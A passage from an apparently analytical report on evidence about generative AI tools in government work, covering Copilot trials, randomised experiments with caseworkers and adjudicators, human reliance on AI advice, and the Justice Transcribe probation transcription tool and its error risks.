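At the Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than comparable non-users, a medium-sized difference by the usual statistical convention. Self-report is much better suited to measuring satisfaction than time savings, because people know how satisfied they are and don't have to imagine a day without the tool. However, the enthusiasts who got licences may have been happier at work to begin with. This explains some of the gap, which was 0.70 before the analysts adjusted for differences between the groups. Without a survey from before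 the trial, they could not rule out that it explains more.

The Australian Treasury surveyed participants in its Copilot trial. The share satisfied with their role rose from 69% to 83%, but the trial had no control group and began a week after the national budget, the busiest time of the ministry's year. Most participants (61%) said that Copilot had not affected their work stress.

The evidence on quality is weaker, because users were judging their own work. At the UK benefits department, 73% of users said the quality of their work had improved. Many said Copilot was good for tone, structure and first drafts, which they then edited. Colleagues' praise for clearer emails gives this some support, but nobody graded a large sample of real documents written with and without Copilot.

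Several trials found particular benefits for neurodivergent staff, such as those with ADHD, autism or dyslexia. In the business department's diaries, they were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff and more likely to recommend it. This is fairly weak statistical evidence, because the department compared seven groups with health conditions or disabilities on two measures each. With 14 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance at the loosest threshold it used.

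The finding is more convincing because people interviewed in different trials described the same kinds of help. An official with ADHD at the benefits department found it easier to stay focused in meetings where many people were talking. A business department official with a hearing disability could relax a little in meetings, knowing that Copilot's notes would cover anything missed. At the Australian Treasury, some people with ADHD or autism said Copilot helped them start tasks they would otherwise put off.

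Staff whose first language is not English also reported gains, though the evidence comes from a few interviews. One at the business department wrote more professionally with Copilot's help and became more ambitious about promotion as a result. In the Australian trial, participants worried that Copilot favoured Western norms, and it misspelled words from First Nations languages.

An average can hide large benefits to a few staff. If one official in twenty saves an hour a day and the others save nothing, the average saving is three minutes a day. When the business department's pilot ended, users with disabilities had the most trouble going back to working without Copilot. The Australian Treasury recommended that staff who face barriers of this kind could get priority for licences.

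## Controlled experiments with public staff

The office-assistant trials relied mostly on users' estimates of the time they saved. Randomised experiments don't depend on such estimates, but few governments have run them with their own staff. Three notable experiments tested AI advice with officials at Ireland's central bank, nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles and adjudicators of unemployment claims in Colorado. The advice raised the caseworkers' scores, helped the central bank officials with one task and hurt their performance on another, and made no measurable difference to the adjudicators.

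### Insurance reports and insurance data in Ireland

The Central Bank of Ireland ran its trial with 143 staff, about 7% of its workforce, and let most of them choose between two tasks. In the documents task, participants answered questions about insurers' published reports on their finances and management, which can run to 100 pages. The AI group used a web application built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and the control group had only the PDF. In the data task, participants answered questions about a large insurance dataset, using either a similar application or an Excel file with summary tables.

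AI helped with the documents. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 4, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues report average scores of 2.21 with AI and 1.89 without, a gain of 17%. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds and scores on an earlier test without AI, the gain was 0.23 points, or about 12%. The AI group finished in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the control group.

The wording of the questions probably inflated the measured gain in quality. Two questions, including one on whether the firm clearly documented its structure, could be answered with a plain yes or no. About 35% of the control group's answers to one and 25% to the other were only a yes or no, and the graders scored these 0 or 1. Fewer than 5% of the AI group's answers were that short, because the application tended to write full answers. An official who had read the report correctly could therefore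 lose marks for being brief.

People who had done badly on the earlier test seemed to gain most. With AI, the bottom half raised their average score from 1.38 to 2.12. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next. The top half can be compared with people who had no AI. Scores fell in both groups on the second task, which was longer and slightly harder, but by 0.39 points with AI and 0.67 without it.

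On the data task, the AI group scored 32.3 out of 40 and the control group scored 36.5. The AI group also took about a minute longer, but that difference could be due to chance. Because staff chose their task, this one attracted many data specialists. Of the 67 people whose earlier scores the researchers compared, 49 had got everything right. People that good have almost no room to improve with an assistant and can easily lose marks by trusting it.

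Letting staff choose does not bias the comparison within each task, because AI was still assigned at random, but it limits whom the results apply to. The trial cannot rule out that an official who rarely opens a spreadsheet might have gained from the same application.

About a quarter of participants dropped out, mostly because of holidays and other work, and the applications failed for up to three hours at a time during the trial week. If those failures led some people in the AI group to drop out, the results leave out some of the people for whom the tool worked worst. The self-reported times could be wrong in either direction, since some people in the AI group said they spent time trying out the tool and checking its answers, which a practised user might not do.

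The size of these effects depends on GPT-4o, which did well when the answer sat in one section of a report and badly when it had to draw on material from throughout the report. Newer models handle both long documents and data analysis better, so the 12% loss on the data task is a poor guide to how a current tool would perform. The variation between tasks may well last longer than the specific effect sizes. *AI and the future of work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot in which 500 people, recruited online rather than from public offices, did one of four general work tasks with or without a model from early 2025. AI raised quality by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on a technical drafting task, without a clear change in time. It cut the time spent interpreting information for others by 42% but did not clearly improve quality, and it made no significant difference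 to time or quality on planning and prioritising work.

*Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, a trial registry entry by Leigh and Wong (2024), describes an Australian experiment on policy work. In it, 10 to 20 public servants would each do four invented policy tasks of up to 30 minutes, two with generative AI and two without, and senior officials would mark the results. The registered end date was October 2024, but the entry still lists the trial as ongoing and has no results. With only 40 to 80 answers in total, the trial could detect only a large effect.

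### Good and bad advice in Los Angeles

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how much a chatbot's advice helps caseworkers in Los Angeles answer questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme once known as food stamps. The caseworkers work for nonprofit organisations, where they help people apply for public benefits but do not decide claims. They may have to know the rules of a dozen programmes.

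The researchers used a language model to generate 770 multiple-choice questions based on mistakes that auditors often find in SNAP cases, and two experienced auditors confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The client can do so only if they are over a certain age or legally disabled.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 of the questions. A control group of 31 saw only the question and a short profile of the client. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared letter by letter as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had chosen every suggestion in advance so they could set how often the chatbot was right. Its accuracy varied between caseworkers across ten levels, from 24 of the 45 questions (53%) to all 45.

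| Accuracy of the chatbot's advice | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

The control group scored 49%, compared with 20–25% for random guessing. The score is low partly by design, because the questions come from errors that government eligibility staff make, and those staff have more SNAP training than the caseworkers in the study. The caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their day-to-day work. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. At their own desks they could check a policy manual or search the web, so they would probably score higher without a chatbot and gain less from one.

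The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy but saved almost no time. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with its advice and 38 without. A benefits office that judged the chatbot only by time saved would overlook that it could make the advice clients receive much more accurate.

### Ignoring right answers and following wrong ones

Caseworkers using the best chatbots scored 76% on average, although copying every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. Ignoring correct AI advice in this way is called underreliance. Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy up to about 80% and then levelled off, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Underreliance was worst on the hard questions, where caseworkers scored 22% on their own and 65% with a chatbot that was never wrong.

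Overreliance, or following wrong AI advice, also caused errors. To measure it, the researchers took the 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion and compared their answers with those of people who saw a correct suggestion or none. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Questions | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Accuracy at which the chatbot stops doing harm |
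|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | just over 80% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | about 55% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | about 17% |

On easy questions, correct chatbot advice raises a caseworker's chance of answering correctly by about 10 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by about 45. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, its advice helps on average only when 10 × *p* is greater than 45 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above roughly 80%. On hard questions, caseworkers have little accuracy to lose, so even an inaccurate chatbot helps.

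These thresholds are rough, because only four of the 35 questions were easy and all were questions that language models had got wrong at some point. But the pattern matters for anyone buying a chatbot, because average accuracy doesn't show it. A tool that is 80% accurate overall could help staff a great deal with obscure rules and still make them worse at routine questions they used to get right.

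Both kinds of error seem to have happened because caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and this rate did not change noticeably with the chatbot's quality. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

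Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would therefore raise scores if the chatbot is nearly always right, but let more errors through if it isn't. Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling users how accurate the tool is overall, or showing the exact policy passage behind each answer for staff to check. They are less hopeful about general warnings, which have worked poorly elsewhere and may also put people off correct answers. The best remedy also depends on staff having time to check. In the experiment, 37% of participants failed a test of whether they read the instructions carefully.

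The results should stay useful after today's chatbots are replaced, because the experiment tested levels of accuracy rather than a particular product. An agency can measure how often a new model answers the agency's own questions correctly and use the experiment's results to estimate how much its staff would gain. The relationship between accuracy and staff gains could still shift. If people come to trust AI more as it improves, both the plateau and the harm from the remaining wrong answers will rise.

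### A real chatbot on caseworkers' desks

The experiment grew out of a chatbot that Nava, a US company that builds digital services for governments, had made for caseworkers. The chatbot was 85% accurate on the experiment's questions, about where caseworkers' scores begin to level off. The researchers also asked it for free-text answers to 89 of the questions, as a caseworker would, and its accuracy was 76%. Real clients' questions don't come with four possible answers, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday use.

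Nava and its partners put this chatbot into a web tool that caseworkers already used to look up benefits. The chatbot launched in spring 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). The pilot lasted 14 weeks and covered 61 caseworkers in six organisations in Los Angeles County. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that about 65% of them used the chatbot and that they sent it an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell as the pilot went on. Offices with a fast intake of many clients used it more than those that worked with the same people for months, and a few caseworkers became heavy users where managers and colleagues encouraged it.

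Caseworkers who liked the chatbot praised its speed and its links to sources, but Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) also lists reasons why people stopped using it. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred the official websites. Many questions were about local services, such as the nearest shelter, but the chatbot covered only state and federal programmes. Some caseworkers also worried that its rules might be out of date.

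Users had mixed opinions of the tool. Its Net Promoter Score, the share who would warmly recommend it minus the share who would not, was 11. Since 40% would recommend it, about 29% would not. Chen and colleagues could not establish whether the tool made caseworkers' jobs easier to learn or less stressful, because the pilot was small and fewer people answered the final survey.

Summaries of the project say that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, a figure repeated in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. This is a relative gain, so a score of 49% would rise to about 69%. The estimate comes from the experiment, where every question came with a suggestion attached. In the pilot, caseworkers had to remember to open the chatbot and type a question, and most did so about once a week or not at all. The effect on the advice clients got must therefore have been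 much smaller than 40%.

### Colorado's unemployment claims

Unemployment insurance in the US pays people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Some claims are easy to settle, such as a layoff that the employer doesn't dispute. In others, the two sides disagree, or a person who resigned mentions unsafe working conditions in passing, and the adjudicator has to send questions to the claimant, the employer or both. Replies can take weeks, and if the questions are poor, the adjudicator has to send more.

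Researchers at Stanford University built a tool for this step with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department, after watching adjudicators work. Many of the adjudicators kept their own files of old questions, from which they copied and edited. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe how the tool works in two steps:

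1. One language model reads the claim and the employer's reply and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the person fell asleep on a night shift.
2. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. A second model then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to before sending.

Both models were small versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. The researchers chose models that could run on the department's own secure computers because claimants' records had to stay there. They trained both on past questionnaires written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

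Managers chose eight adjudicators partly by interest and availability, so they were not a random sample. Each worked through about ten old claims a week, randomly assigned to start with or without the tool and then switching every week. The researchers gave each of 200 claims, all from people who had quit their jobs, to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. One adjudicator left midway after a promotion, and the trial produced 788 questionnaires.

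Six members of the department's quality and management staff then judged the questionnaires. They saw two for the same claim side by side, without knowing where either came from, and said which was better to send. They judged questionnaires from the two randomised groups, ones the model had written with no human editing, and the ones the department had sent when the claim was live.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it regularly or sometimes, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. Only half thought it saved them time, and the measured saving of four seconds per questionnaire could easily be due to chance. The tool made quick cases a little quicker, but in complex cases adjudicators spent the time it saved on editing its draft. Questionnaires with follow-up questions grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, which means slightly more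 work for claimants and employers. Across 750 comparisons, the reviewers showed no significant preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool.

### Why past cases and user ratings misled

Colorado's result would have looked much better if the researchers had compared the tool only with past practice. The reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the department's old ones in 54% of comparisons, preferred the old ones in 31%, and rated the rest equal. Magesh and colleagues say the model significantly outperformed the historical questionnaires. But with only 90 comparisons, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, since a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

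The questionnaires from adjudicators who worked without AI beat the old ones by a wider margin. Reviewers preferred them in 56% of comparisons and the old ones in 26%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. So something about the trial improved the work, whether or not adjudicators used the tool.

There are three likely reasons, and the trial can't separate them. The adjudicators may have been better than average. They had no backlog pressing on them, and the trial's software showed all the facts of a claim in one place. They also knew that somebody would study their work, which often makes people take more care (the Hawthorne effect).

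All three would also be present in most government pilots, where keen volunteers try a new tool with extra support and attention. If Colorado had given the tool to these eight adjudicators and compared the results with old cases, the questionnaires would probably have improved and all eight would have praised the tool. Managers would have had two good reasons to buy it, but they would not have learned that the same people did equally well without it. Only a control group working in the same conditions could have shown this. The need for a control group doesn't depend on the model, though a stronger one might well have drafted questions that needed less editing.

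The trial does not show that the tool is useless, because with only eight participants it could have missed a modest benefit. Magesh and colleagues also argue that the tool would help in a crisis, when an agency has a flood of claims and many new staff, and that it does about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. However, the trial did not test the tool in a crisis, and their own data are less favourable than the comparison with experienced adjudicators suggests, because reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' questions to the model's unedited ones.

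The researchers' best evidence for the argument comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Without the tool, these two wrote weaker questionnaires than the others did, but with it the gap disappeared. This fits with the gains by weaker readers in Ireland, but it rests on only two people, whom the researchers singled out because of answers they gave after using the tool. A trial with newly hired adjudicators could settle the question. It would also need to measure outcomes for claimants that the Colorado trial did not, such as how many rounds of questions they face, how long they wait for a decision and how often they appeal.

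### How well people catch AI's mistakes

The usual safeguard against AI errors is to have a person review the output before anyone acts on it. Unemployment agencies have particular reason to want this review, since a Michigan system falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants of fraud. The evidence on how well reviewers perform is mixed.

Colorado's adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the raw ones. Magesh and colleagues take these results as a sign that adjudicators neither over- nor underrelied on the tool. The data are stronger evidence against underreliance than against overreliance, because an adjudicator can reword every question in a draft and still not notice that a crucial one is missing.

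The Los Angeles caseworkers did much worse at catching errors, and so did people in a laboratory study. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate, which is when an agency most needs a reviewer.

Training may help people reject an algorithm's wrong advice without making them more likely to accept its correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.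 The comparison can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets also differ from the public in age and were selected by the academy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, reports that how much people overrely on a tool also varies with the task, the design of the software and whether anyone holds them to account. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of AI tools that advise judges on bail and sentencing and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions. Judges may be ignoring good advice, or the advice may add nothing to what they already know.

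The best case for human review comes from a US child-protection agency. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they can look into only about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams could also see, for some families, a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of entering foster care. When teams had the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the agency investigated no more families in total.

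The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions but did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to weigh the new allegation against the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done by itself. They calculated this rather than testing it, because the agency could not legally or practically let an algorithm decide alone.

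Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, the child-protection workers had information that the algorithm lacked, including what the caller had just said, so they had a basis for disagreeing with it. A caseworker reading a suggested answer about an unfamiliar SNAP rule can check it only against an imperfect memory of their training. The child-protection workers also discussed each case as a group, and the trial's gains were largest in the more complicated cases.

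*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool that helps people review debt-collection cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. The tool highlights and cites the relevant passages, and reviewers who used it were faster and more accurate. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important parts of a complaint cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights keep readers looking at the original document, where mistakes are easier to spot.

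An agency that relies on human review can use the Los Angeles method to measure how well that review works. It could add correct suggestions and a few it knows to be wrong to a test batch of closed cases, then count how many wrong ones its staff catch and how many correct ones they reject.

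## Transcription tools and their usage records

Trials and experiments follow a limited group of staff for a limited time. Once a public body gives a tool to its whole workforce, the software's logs provide further evidence because they count every use. One of the best-documented cases is Justice Transcribe, which records and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but only the number of meetings comes from the logs.

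### A short-staffed service

Probation officers supervise people serving sentences in the community and people who have left prison. They must write up their meetings because a colleague, a court or the police may later rely on the record to judge how dangerous somebody is. In March 2025 the service supervised 241,540 people with the equivalent of 5,636 full-time Probation Officers, 79% of its target, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). The Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance* adds that the service met only 26% of its targets and aimed to cut workloads by 25%. The Sentencing Act 2026 will bring more work by increasing the use of community sentences.

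Justice Transcribe turns recorded conversations into text, then summarises and structures the text as a case record. The Ministry of Justice built the tool itself and piloted it in 2025. The ministry reported early results in which staff spent 75% less time on notes and rated the tool 4.5 out of 5. After a day of ten appointments, one officer finished all the notes before leaving at 8pm, the first time the officer had done so before going home.

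The ministry's AI unit later reported a 50% cut in note-taking time. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, cites this figure. Savings often shrink when a tool moves from a pilot into ordinary offices, though the ministry may instead have measured them differently.

The ministry gave the tool to all probation officers between February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* puts their number at over 12,000. That is more than twice the number of Probation Officers in post a year earlier, so the figure probably includes other grades of staff who supervise people on probation.

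### Where the 200,000 hours come from

The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) first appeared in February and reported 150,000 meetings since 7 October 2025. The count reached 800,000 by 2 June, 1.2 million by 29 July and 1.5 million by 14 September.

The Ministry of Justice estimates the time saved by multiplying the number of meetings by ten minutes, which gives 200,000 hours for the 1.2 million meetings in July. The probation service's workforce team calls the ten-minute figure a "broad operational assumption". The ministry warns that the total is illustrative, not a formal statistical estimate, and that it ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, how staff use the tool and how good the summaries are.

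The ministry gives no total for any other assumption, but the July total would fall to 100,000 hours at five minutes a meeting and to 60,000 at three minutes.

A saving of three minutes is plausible. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, cites an evaluation of similar tools for clinicians, known as AI scribes, that covered more than 17,000 patient encounters and found savings of two to three minutes per consultation. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports these results. Probation meetings may well need longer notes than a visit to the doctor, so ten minutes could be about right. If the tool halves the time spent on a note and saves ten minutes, the average note used to take 20 minutes. Timing a few hundred notes written without the tool would show whether that is true.

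The ministry now presents the estimate somewhat less cautiously. In June it told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, based on the estimate of ten minutes per meeting. It has since reported that the tool "has saved" more than 160,000 hours, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*. That is roughly one million meetings multiplied by the same ten minutes. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, has also promised that AI will save "thousands of days" of the ministry's staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026).

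### The forecast of 450,000 hours a year

In June the Ministry of Justice also published a forecast that the tool would save staff who manage sentences around 450,000 hours of work a year. The ministry called this a modelled estimate based on assumptions about adoption, time saved per meeting and the number of meetings a year, but did not give their values. If it also assumed that the tool saves ten minutes per meeting, the forecast would require 2.7 million meetings a year.

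The table shows how close staff are to that. These rates are estimated from the growth between the ministry's published totals, assuming the same pace lasts for a year, and are not the ministry's own.

| Period | New meetings | Meetings a year at this pace | Hours a year at 10 minutes each | Hours a year at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October to 12 February | 150,000 | 0.4 million | 70,000 | 35,000 |
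| 12 February to 2 June | 650,000 | 2.2 million | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| 2 June to 29 July | 400,000 | 2.6 million | 425,000 | 215,000 |
| 29 July to 14 September | 300,000 | 2.3 million | 390,000 | 195,000 |

The pace in June and July was about 5% below that required to meet the forecast. It then slowed a little, perhaps because of summer holidays. The ministry rounds its totals down ("over 800,000", "over 1.2 million"), so the true number of new meetings in June and July could be between 300,000 and 500,000, or 1.9 to 3.2 million a year. The number of meetings in the forecast is therefore plausible, but the assumed saving of ten minutes per meeting is much less certain. If the real saving is five minutes, staff would have to record 5.4 million meetings a year to meet the forecast, about double the current pace.

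Even the full forecast saving of 450,000 hours is modest for a service of this size. Shared among 12,000 staff, it is 37.5 hours each a year, or about ten minutes per working day. That is roughly 2% of their working time, while the service wants to cut workload by 25%. If fewer than 12,000 people manage sentences, the saving per person is larger, but the group would have to be very small for it to approach 25%. The forecast equals the working time of about 270 people, while the service was short of 1,479 Probation Officers in March 2025.

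### What the logs record

The logs are good evidence of adoption. Staff can exaggerate their use of a tool in a survey, but a count of recorded meetings doesn't depend on their memory. The counts also show that use lasted beyond the first few weeks, unlike use of the benefits chatbot in Los Angeles.

The usage records are less informative about who uses the tool. Staff recorded about 400,000 meetings over the 41 working days between early June and late July, or fewer than one a day for each of the 12,000 staff, though the officer in the pilot had ten appointments in one day. Either many officers seldom use the tool or most record only some of their meetings, but the average doesn't show which. The ministry says its count does not include all probation meetings but doesn't estimate what share it covers.

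Staff ratings help only a little. By June, officers had submitted over 63,000 reviews in the app, about one for every 13 meetings, with an average of 4.7 out of 5. The ministry warns that the reviews are voluntary and may not represent all users. Officers who rate a summary straight after a meeting also can't account for mistakes that colleagues find months later.

The releases contain no measure of accuracy. The tool has been used in 1.5 million meetings, but the ministry's explorer still lists its entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard as in progress. The standard is the UK government's system for publishing how its algorithms work.

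The logs also don't show whether the people on probation do any better. The ministry says the tool lets officers spend more time on rehabilitation, which might reduce reoffending. It could have tested this by giving the tool to some probation offices a year before the others and comparing reoffending rates, but the national rollout took about two months, so no such comparison is possible. An evaluator could still compare people whose supervision ended before the rollout with people supervised afterwards, but the new sentencing law changes who is on probation, so its effects would be hard to separate from the tool's.

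The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, an October 2026 case study of the tool, is more positive. The auditors use the tool as a practical example for other public bodies and describe five steps: finding where an organisation could work better, building something that suits the staff who will use it, rolling it out widely, securing lasting gains, and making the new way of working routine.

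The lessons include involving frontline staff, testing a tool before wider use and collecting feedback afterwards so that the gains last. The most useful lesson for measurement is that securing the gains is a separate step after the rollout, so a department can finish the rollout with excellent usage figures before it has started to secure the gains.

The case study's evidence of benefits comes from staff, who reported that they spent less time writing notes, kept better records and engaged better with the people they supervise. This evidence has the usual weaknesses of self-report. The case study also repeats the forecast of 450,000 hours. The National Audit Office published the case study among its "insights", which pass on good practice, rather than its reports, which examine value for money, so it isn't an audit of the savings.

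Time saved on notes is also unlikely to reduce spending. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026) states that the ministry has to find savings of £356 million over the spending review period, partly through digital reform. But the probation service can't fill a fifth of its Probation Officer posts, so faster note-taking gives it little reason to cut posts. The extra time could still be valuable to the officers and the people they supervise.

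### What social workers say about these tools

Social workers, who also spend much of their time writing up conversations, have used similar tools for longer. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study of these tools. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on care law. They sorted the interviews by theme and reported five main findings, which Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* lists.

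Almost all the social workers said the tools brought benefits, though not everyone gained equally. They valued having less administrative work, a better work-life balance and being able to give more attention to the person in front of them, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. A count of minutes saved would not show that a social worker could look at a frightened child during a visit instead of typing.

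The councils mostly evaluated efficiency and paid much less attention to the effects on people who receive care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute called the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Budget pressure helps explain this focus on efficiency, since councils adopted the tools to save time amid staff shortages and tight finances.

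Each social worker has to check the output and is fully responsible for the record. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, writing for Global Government Forum, says some social workers spend minutes on checking and others spend hours (Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*). This variation affects any estimate that multiplies the number of meetings by a fixed time saving. A two-minute check of a summary saves a lot of time but may miss errors, while comparing the summary with the whole transcript may save no time.

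The interviews can't show how often errors occur, because 39 people described what they remembered and nobody compared their notes with recordings. They are much better evidence of the kinds of error that happen and how staff deal with them. The Probation Institute, a professional body, sees many parallels with its own field (*Scribe and Prejudice*).

### Errors in the official record

The Ada Lovelace study found that the tools had put harmful inaccuracies into official documents. According to CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group, the tools in some cases wrongly recorded that a person had suicidal thoughts. Such an entry could change how every later professional treats that person. At least 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, so even a rare error could affect many people.

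Some errors occur because a tool mishears the speaker, for instance when it struggles with an accent. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes making such mistakes. A garbled drug name at least looks odd to a doctor who reads the note.

Errors of meaning are harder to spot because the sentence reads well. Sebastian Fox and three co-authors ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and reported errors in about one note in three, though that figure depends on how they defined and counted an error. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace. One scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). Probation meetings often include similar reversals.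 If a man says he thought about contacting his former partner but decided against it, a summary that omits the decision could make him look much more dangerous.

These tests were of medical products, so the error rate does not apply to Justice Transcribe. Newer models may also be better at following a speaker who changes their mind.

A careful officer can catch such a mistake by reading the summary soon after the meeting, but other errors show up only when somebody compares many summaries. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that AI summaries of care notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and tended to omit similar needs in women or describe them as less serious. Each summary might look reasonable to the social worker who checks it, so looking for this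 bias is a job for the council or the supplier.

Courts rely on some of these records. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is damaging the integrity of written documents and poses significant risks for family justice, where judges decide, for example, whether a child can stay at home.

Other software can also use AI-written notes. Probation's case management system already has an AI search function that finds relevant case notes, and the ministry uses another tool, Laurium, to extract data from free-text records for research and policy. A mistake in one summary could therefore reach people who never met the person concerned and cannot check it from memory.

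### Work that moves elsewhere

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues question whether saving time on notes saves time overall. Their paper gives the academics' own views, which are not necessarily the inspectorate's. They point out that careful checking can add to an officer's workload, and that a tool can reduce one person's paperwork while increasing another's. Hertfordshire police tried using language models to write witness statements, which saved time for the officers who took them. But the police and prosecutors then had to disclose every version of each statement, and a count of the officers' saved minutes would not include that extra work.

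The same paper challenges the idea that less note-taking always means a better relationship. Writing by hand may be part of how an officer listens and shows interest. Hassey and Gooch similarly argue that GPs do some of their clinical reasoning while writing the note, and Dr Gooch has stopped using an AI scribe. Many social workers in the Ada Lovelace study had the opposite experience, so the effect probably differs between people and kinds of meeting. The NHS evaluation tried to measure it and found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. The ministry could measure this in probation meetings.

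McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also worry about overreliance, especially when staff have heavy workloads, and about who is accountable when an AI error causes harm. They want the Probation Service to complete and publish a checklist before it adopts any AI tool, and to withdraw tools that turn out to do harm. In November 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care issued guidance on using AI in social care, which it describes in *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

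The ministry has commissioned a study of Justice Transcribe's accuracy for a different use, producing court transcripts. Victims can wait weeks for a transcript of a criminal trial and pay hundreds or thousands of pounds. The courts service will test whether the tool can produce transcripts to the required standard, according to New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the courts to keep the audio so people can check the text against it.

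The ministry could test probation records in a similar way, by recording a few hundred meetings, with consent, and asking experienced officers to compare the audio with the summaries. Checking only the transcripts would not be enough, because a tool can transcribe every word correctly and still summarise the meeting wrongly. The officers would also need to check some notes written without the tool, since people who write up ten meetings from memory at the end of the day make mistakes too, and an AI summary with a few errors might still be the better record.

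## Chatbots for the public and applications written with AI

A probation officer can correct an AI summary of a meeting because the officer was there. But no official reads a chatbot's answer to a member of the public before that person acts on it, and the person would find it hard to spot a mistake. Even the Los Angeles caseworkers, who help people claim benefits, could hardly tell a chatbot's good advice from bad. An agency that offers a public chatbot therefore has to measure for itself how often the answers are right and whether they solve people's problems.

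Members of the public also use their own chatbots to write applications, complaints and appeals, which can give an agency more work than its own tools save.

### How a chatbot tied to official documents works

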